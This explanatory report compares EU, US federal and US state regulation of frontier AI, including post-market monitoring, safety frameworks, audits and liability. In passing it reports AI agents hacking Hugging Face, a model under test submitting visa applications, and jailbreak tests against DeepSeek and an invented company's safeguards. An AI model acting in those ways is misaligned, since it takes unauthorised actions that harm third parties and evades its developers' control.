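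To monitor a hiring tool after release, the vendor would probably need error rates for different groups of applicants, a record of how often recruiters overrule the software, and some measure of how applications are changing. A log of crashes and complaints would not be enough. Where relevant, the vendor must also study how the tool interacts with other AI systems. It would want to know, for example, whether the tool favours CVs written by a chatbot.

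Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to analyse monitoring data regularly as part of risk management, so a provider that discovers a new risk has to evaluate it. If the provider does not, its risk management no longer complies with the Act.

Monitoring after release has two weak points. First, the vendor depends on its customers for most of the data, and an employer that looks only at the people it hired will never learn whom it wrongly rejected. Second, police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data. They have good reasons for secrecy, but their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

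The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This lets providers fit monitoring to their own products, but authorities will find it harder to compare error rates across providers.

### A hiring tool that gets worse

Suppose a vendor sells software that screens CVs, and the high-risk rules already apply. Before testing it, the vendor sets a 5% limit on wrongful rejections, meaning that a trained recruiter would have kept no more than five of every 100 applicants the tool rejects. The tool scores exactly 5%. A year later, recruiters at one employer reread 200 randomly chosen rejected applications and find 18 (9%) that they would have kept.

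The increase could be bad luck. If the true rate were still 5%, the recruiters would expect to find about ten, with a standard error of:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points

The rise of four points is about 2.6 standard errors. If the true rate were still 5%, only about one sample in 80 would contain 18 or more wrongful rejections, so the tool has probably got worse. The sample is too small to show by how much, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. An employer that rejects 10,000 applicants a year would wrongly turn away 400 more people if the rate rose from 5% to 9%.

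According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the vendor must act as soon as it has reason to consider that the tool no longer complies. It doesn't need proof, and 2.6 standard errors is surely reason enough. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate, and tell any other customers whose copies are affected.

Now suppose that 60 of the 200 applicants were over 50, and that 11 of the 18 mistakes involved this group. The error rate is 18% for older applicants and 5% for everyone else. That looks like age discrimination, which is a risk to fundamental rights. The vendor must immediately investigate the cause together with the employer. It must also inform the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that checks products after sale, and may have to file a serious incident report, which has its own deadline.

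The cause might be an update to the underlying language model that changed how it processes long work histories. If the repair substantially modifies the tool, the vendor has to repeat the conformity assessment. Changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so a system designed to keep learning does not need a new assessment each time it changes as planned.

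According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, such as an employer using a high-risk hiring tool, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and pass relevant findings to the provider. If the employer has reason to think that the tool threatens applicants' rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them.

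Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, according to a commentary titled *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council of June 13 2024*. This duty does not cover ordinary private employers. Neither article expressly requires an employer to reconsider people it has already rejected, who would have to rely on discrimination law.

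If the vendor and the employer do nothing, the authority can evaluate the tool itself. It can order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. If the vendor doesn't comply, the authority can take the tool off its national market and notify the other member states. This is a strong power, but the authority first has to hear about the problem, which in the example depends on the employer's choice to reread 200 rejections.

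### What the Code asks of model providers

Article 72 covers high-risk systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to post-market monitoring of models with systemic risk, gathering information on whether the risk is still acceptable. The Code suggests methods including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, searches of public forums for signs of misuse, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage records. Signatories also commit to give independent evaluators free access to their released models.

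The invented company Halden released its model after testers got past the safeguards in 1% of attempts. Three months later, someone posted a trick online that works 90% of the time. Halden's case for release depended on a limit of 2%, so it must now reassess the risk, repair the safeguards and send the AI Office an updated model report without waiting for the next six-monthly update.

Halden must also make someone responsible for noticing problems. The Code requires signatories to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

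Halden can see more than the hiring vendor can, because its model runs on Halden's own computers. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot observe use this way, since anyone can run a copy privately. It can still search public forums and listen to outside researchers, but it will miss most of what people do with the model.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the main high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, the monitoring duty, which has therefore formally applied since August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the monitoring duty does not yet cover any systems.

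The treatment of older systems may matter more than the dates. The new rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit before that date. If the hiring vendor sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment or a monitoring plan. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

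The Omnibus also changed the substance of the rules:

- **Safety components.** Software that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.
- **Machinery.** AI in machinery moves to the EU's machinery law, into which the Commission must write equivalent requirements by August 2028.
- **Overlapping duties.** By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's duties there.
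- **Supervision.** The AI Office gains sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, it would answer to the AI Office. The vendor in the example, which uses another company's model, answers to a national authority.

The Omnibus loosened parts of the Act, but it also banned AI "nudification" apps. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause on regulation.

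### Was the delay justified?

The argument for delay is that Europe wasn't ready. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but seven months later the Commission's list showed central contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. In June 2026, Austria had still not appointed the authorities that would approve notified bodies and check products, according to a tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

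Technical standards were also late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the high-risk requirements into detailed specifications, but they missed the August 2025 deadline. Standards are voluntary, but the Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty", because companies can learn from them what to do and authorities what to check. Without them, the hiring vendor would have to guess what "sufficiently representative" data means, and authorities in any of the 27 member states could disagree. Parliament and the member states concluded that keeping the original date would add costs that outweighed the benefits.

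However, the delay leaves people who apply for jobs and loans without the protection for longer. The European Commission says existing law is insufficient for the problems AI can cause, such as hiring decisions that nobody can explain. The delay also rewards governments for missing their own deadline. Because older systems are exempt, some products that go on sale during the extra months will stay outside the rules permanently.

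The argument for delay is good for conformity assessment, because a vendor needs to know what it is assessing against. The argument is much weaker for deployers' duties. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is screening them, keep logs for six months or put a competent person in charge. Legislators could have started those duties on time, which would have helped people while the harder questions were being settled.

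The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready. The standards bodies' methods have also drawn criticism. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that these bodies develop the AI standards more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She has good reason to ask, since the bodies will decide much of what the Act requires in practice and voters cannot remove them.

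## The American federal position: companies police themselves

Europe's late standards illustrate a common American argument against AI rules, that legislators cannot keep up with the technology. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles in an earlier report by a House task force, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The report was less than two years old, so on Johnson's view a statute based on it would already be out of date.

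President Trump argues that outsiders lack the expertise to police frontier models. He told reporters that the models are very complex and that it's "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. Vice President JD Vance would also rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

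Companies that cause harm also risk losing customers and being sued. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Trump expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI.

Trump also describes AI development as a race with China in which there is no "second place", according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says innovation and safety do not conflict because companies are developing technology for both. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University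 of Southern California, similarly told the AP that developers need latitude to improve the safety of models as well as their capabilities.

Johnson's argument is strong against detailed technical requirements, such as a fixed compute threshold, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents or hire an auditor, which would make sense however models work. Trump's point about expertise is a good reason for developers to run the tests, but not for letting them decide alone whether the results are good enough. Boeing, for example, knows its aircraft better than the Federal Aviation Administration does, but still needs the agency to certify them.

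Lawsuits put pressure on companies, but they work best when a court has a standard to apply. As Duball notes, it's hard to assess who is liable for what without concrete rules. If the US really is far ahead of China, it has time for a few weeks of testing. Competition with China is a stronger argument against regulation if the lead is short, but even then it depends on how much delay a particular rule would cause.

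### How a company governs itself

The large American developers had safety frameworks before the European Code of Practice existed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

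OpenAI set two capability thresholds for each danger. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a model with "Critical" capability could create new ones. For example, a model reaches High if it would give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

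Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on a model before deciding whether to release it. Specialists examine the model more closely if it may be near a threshold. Staff then write up what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews their reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process.

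In July 2025, OpenAI applied this process to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice make a biological weapon, but decided as a precaution to treat it as High. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to watch for them, and offered rewards to people who found ways around the safeguards. At launch, it published a *system card*, a public document that describes a model's tests, known risks and safeguards.

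The precaution was sensible, because nobody can directly test whether a model helps novices make weapons without helping some of them do so. But the evidence was ambiguous, and a company in more of a hurry could have concluded from the same results that the model was below the threshold, released it without the extra safeguards, and still followed its framework.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must remain more protective than the rival. These are decent conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. In this clause, OpenAI is unusually frank in admitting the competitive pressure that supporters of European rules cite.

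Self-governance can still stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, the AP reports. No federal law required it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". This is good evidence that a company's own standards can lead it to accept a setback. On the day Altman spoke, however, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack, according to Duball.

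### Federal policy from January 2025 to June 2026

Three days after revoking President Biden's reporting order, President Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan.

*Winning the Race*, the plan published in July 2025, has more than 90 recommendations, mostly about removing regulation, building data centres faster and exporting American AI. It also recommends research into how models work internally and how to control them, and it gives CAISI the job of testing frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The president's order of December 2025 then directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which the next section covers. None of these documents placed a new safety duty on a developer.

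The administration's tone changed after April 2026, when Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and offered it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems first. The administration had treated AI safety mostly as an obstacle to growth, but a model that could break into computer networks was a more familiar kind of problem.

In June 2026, the president signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review window for frontier models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest cyber capabilities, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

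The Biden order did not let officials block a launch either. It required developers to send in their test results, whereas the Trump order invites them to hand over the model. An agency can learn far more from access to a model than from the company's test results. But developers can decline, and the government most needs access to the models of those that would. Developers that want defence contracts at least have a commercial reason to accept.

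### Testing by agreement

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, so that it could test them and suggest improvements. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but the testing continued. OpenAI named CAISI among its partners in 5,000 hours of attempts to make GPT-5 misbehave before its launch that August.

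CAISI can test some models without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 it reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI had a political interest in that result, since its task includes comparing American and Chinese AI, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of test.

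The strongest American models are closed, so CAISI depends on their developers for access. It cannot compel a company to provide a model or to fix the problems that testers find. A developer that expects an embarrassing report can decline to renew its agreement, so CAISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Developers cannot withdraw from the European AI Office's oversight in this way.

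### The Joint Commitment

By September 2026, some of the industry's leaders wanted to slow down, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the most outspoken. On 29 September, the president said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Later that day he met Amodei and other executives at the White House, and they signed an accord. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

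The document is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but the president published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The president signed an order the same day replacing the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

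Trump and Amodei signed the accord, as did Nvidia's Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Meta had refused to sign the European Code of Practice. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord.

The accord fills two pages, one of them signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

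1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and *alignment* (whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
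3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors. They must see that the company fixes what these reports identify.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord adds that "it may make sense" over time "to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

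This is broader than European law in one respect, because the first layer expressly covers training and mentions the problem behind that summer's hacking incidents, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

The structure resembles the one companies use for financial reporting, in which accountants keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits them and a board committee oversees everyone. It's a sensible model to copy, because large companies know how to run it. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards that American law requires public companies to use, and there are no agreed equivalents for AI yet.

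Suppose Halden, the invented company from the European example, had signed the accord. In the first round of tests, its testers got past the safeguards in 12 of 100 attempts, while its own limit was two. The internal team would report the failure, and the board committee would have to make sure Halden repaired the safeguards. But the four layers don't require Halden to finish the repair before it releases the model, or even to set a limit. If it had set the limit at 15, an auditor could truthfully report that the safeguards were working as intended. By contrast, the European Code commits Halden to set a measurable limit and meet it before release.

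The four layers do not require companies to publish anything or to tell the government about problems. Some signatories already did much of what they promised, so the accord may change little for them beyond formalising who reports to whom. It could change more at a company whose safety team has no way to reach the board.

### A task force and a timetable

At the signing, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He announced them on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

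A State Department spokesman told Semafor that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and this early incident prompted the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they did not announce a penalty.

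On 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks and other failures. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account that Stan cites.

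The accord had no dates until the task force met the six signatories on 3 December. (SpaceX now represents xAI, which it owns.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

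These dates are useful because, from January, anyone can ask Google or Meta which auditor it hired, and a company with no answer will look bad. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor and none for completing the audit. The signatories also have not said when the safeguards must be fully in place. Oddly, companies will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check.

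The choice of auditor is another gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter terms, but the question is fair, and a later section addresses it.

The task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry group in 2023 to share safety research and practices. A single channel is convenient for a small task force, and companies could use the forum to agree on common standards. But the forum is accountable to its members, and if officials mostly hear from the industry collectively, they may find it harder to notice when one company is doing much less than the others.

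### When a company breaks its word

The main objection to the accord is that companies face no consequences for breaching it. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith, given that hacking incidents will do more damage as models improve.

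Defenders can reasonably reply that the accord "is a start", as Zuckerberg said, and not the only thing the companies will ever do. Congress is at an impasse, so the realistic alternative in September was probably no federal commitment at all. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation and calls the framework "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. If companies try the four layers voluntarily, legislators can later write the ones that work into law, which is better than designing a rule by guesswork, provided that somebody outside the companies can see the results.

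General law may also give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their published privacy policies. A developer that advertised an independent safety audit and never commissioned one would risk legal action. Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors, as Duball notes, but then made its chairman one of the task force's leaders. Still, the accord uses such loose terms, including "robust" for companies' controls, that only a flagrant breach would make an easy case.

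The accord could also ease competitive pressure among developers. A company loses less by slowing down for audits if it expects its five main rivals to do the same, and all six signed on the same day. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers made no commitments. Each signatory also needs some way to know that the others are complying. Without published audit results, a developer that suspects its rivals of breaking their commitments has as much reason to break its own as it had to cut corners before the accord.

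Some of the companies apparently want firmer oversight. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI later discussed a body that would test models before deployment. They first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they were reportedly planning to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

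FINRA is an awkward precedent for creating an AI standards body without Congress. It can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, but only because federal law requires firms that trade with the public to join such an organisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Without such a law, an AI standards body could at most expel a member, which could keep selling its models.

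## The American states and courts: binding law around self-governance

A developer that signs the Joint Commitment and then ignores its own safety rules faces no federal penalty, but it has faced one in California since 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Self-governance therefore fairly describes federal policy, but only part of how the country as a whole regulates AI. State laws make some company promises legally binding, and courts can make a company pay for harm regardless of what it promised.

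### California makes companies keep their own rules

SB 53 followed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then asked a working group for a new approach. A California State Assembly analysis calls the resulting bill "much narrower than its predecessor". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, finds this typical, with the strictest bills failing and those that mirrored what companies already did becoming law.

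The law covers *catastrophic risk*, which the text in AGORA defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Discrimination against job applicants falls outside the definition, however many people it affects.

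California's law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, decides whether to release a model, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law therefore expressly applies before a model goes on sale, whereas the European Act may not.

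**Transparency reports.** With each new model, every frontier developer publishes basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Every three months, they send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

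**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish or silence safety staff who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

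The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including if a developer fails to comply with its own framework.

That last provision is central to the law. Halden, the invented developer, promised to release its model only if safeguards blocked at least 98% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. In the first tests they blocked 88%. If Halden had released the model anyway, it would have broken Californian law, even though California doesn't require a 98% block rate or specify how to test safeguards. The Attorney General would only have to compare what Halden wrote with what it did. Companies write the technical content themselves and can revise it whenever they like, which is a good answer to the complaint that legislators can't keep up with the technology.

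Developers can also revise their frameworks when it suits them. They have 30 days after making a material change to publish it with a justification. Halden could apparently lower its limit to 85% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the public three weeks later. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Halden couldn't invent a reason, but it could say that its competitors accept 85%, which might well be true.

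The law also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on federal AI legislation, that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

### New York retreated and Illinois added audits

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter model, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

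Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March amendments removed the annual independent audit requirement for large developers, the section protecting whistleblowers, and a ban on deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

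Hochul's objection has some force against the ban, since a developer could not easily tell which risks were unreasonable. It doesn't justify dropping the audits or the whistleblower protection, because the legislature could have added any missing detail.

The amended law goes further than California's in a few places. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Large developers must file an ownership statement and pay towards the cost of supervision. The Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, including new reporting requirements. It could use that power against frameworks as thin as xAI's, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies very closely.

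Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, calls the law's requirement for annual independent audits the first in the nation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

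The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

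In the Halden example, the auditor would find that the company had released a model at 88% when its own limit was 98%. But the auditor might not find this until months after the release, and wouldn't have to consider whether 98% was good enough. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers as little trouble as possible, since developers choose and pay them. Illinois gave its agency no explicit power to write rules that would prevent this.

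| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Frontier whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

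Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so a large developer could hardly avoid all of them. People in other states benefit too, because they can read the frameworks that companies publish on their websites.

### Lawsuits and deceptive claims

These laws let state officials seek penalties, but they do not compensate anyone. A person injured by an AI system has to sue under *tort law*, the ordinary law of civil wrongs. A negligence claim requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A product liability claim requires proof of a defect.

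American courts have begun to apply these old rules to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before his suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on either point.

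A claim over a catastrophic misuse would be harder. If criminals used Halden's model to shut down a hospital, Halden would argue that the criminals caused the harm. The hospital might not know which model they used. But if Halden had released the model in breach of its own 98% limit, the hospital could show the jury that Halden itself had considered those safeguards inadequate. Such a breach would be hard to explain, although a company's internal rule doesn't settle what reasonable care requires. SB 53 helps potential plaintiffs by making large developers publish such rules.

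The Federal Trade Commission can act on a deceptive claim before it causes injury, but the claim must be likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The commission said the detector scored 53% in testing. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

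Federal enforcement also depends on who runs the commission. In December 2025, it cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the president's AI Action Plan. State attorneys general can step in, because every state has its own consumer protection law. In 2024, for example, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's claims about how rarely its medical software made things up. A later section covers California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

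Consumer protection law is hard to apply to safety frameworks, though. Few customers read one before buying a subscription, so a company could argue that a false statement in it misled nobody. SB 53's ban on false statements avoids this problem because it applies even if no customer was misled.

### The hiring tool in an American court

In Europe, the vendor of the CV-sorting tool will have to assess it before sale and monitor it afterwards. US federal law requires neither, but anti-discrimination law applies to the tool's results.

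Suppose 1,000 people apply to an American employer that uses the tool. It passes 30 of the 300 applicants aged 40 or over (10%) and 140 of the 700 younger ones (20%). The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers from the age of 40. Nobody intended to reject older people, so they would have to allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. If age made no difference, the gap between the two pass rates would have a standard error of:

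√(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/300 + 1/700)) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The 0.17 is the overall pass rate. The ten-point gap is about 3.9 standard errors, and the Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard errors as suspicious. The employer could still win by proving that the tool relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as recent experience with particular software.

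Older applicants may be unable to bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only existing employees can. But a federal judge in California has allowed such a claim against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. The judge ruled in 2024 that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide.

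Private lawsuits matter more than they used to, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Local rules partly make up for this. New York City has required annual bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, but the audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would miss bias against older applicants.

Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 AI law would have required both the vendor and the employer to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Businesses objected, the legislature postponed the law, and SB 189 has replaced it with requirements that Bullock describes as less onerous and more business-friendly.

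The European rules are better at finding a faulty tool early, because the vendor has to look for faults. An American employer has no general duty to review its rejections. But if applicants sue, the court can make the vendor hand over its records, and wrongly rejected applicants can win compensation, which the EU's AI Act doesn't provide.

### Should states regulate AI development at all?

The White House wants Congress to preempt state rules on how companies build models. It calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A company trains a model once and sells it in all 50 states, so a change in training required by California also affects people in Texas, who can't vote for California's lawmakers. Complying with 50 different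 sets of requirements could also be expensive, particularly for smaller developers.

State officials answer that they would not have to act if Congress did. Before he signed the Illinois bill, Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reports. Supporters also dispute the cost. A campaigner for AI safety laws argues in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) that the leading states are converging on a de facto national standard.

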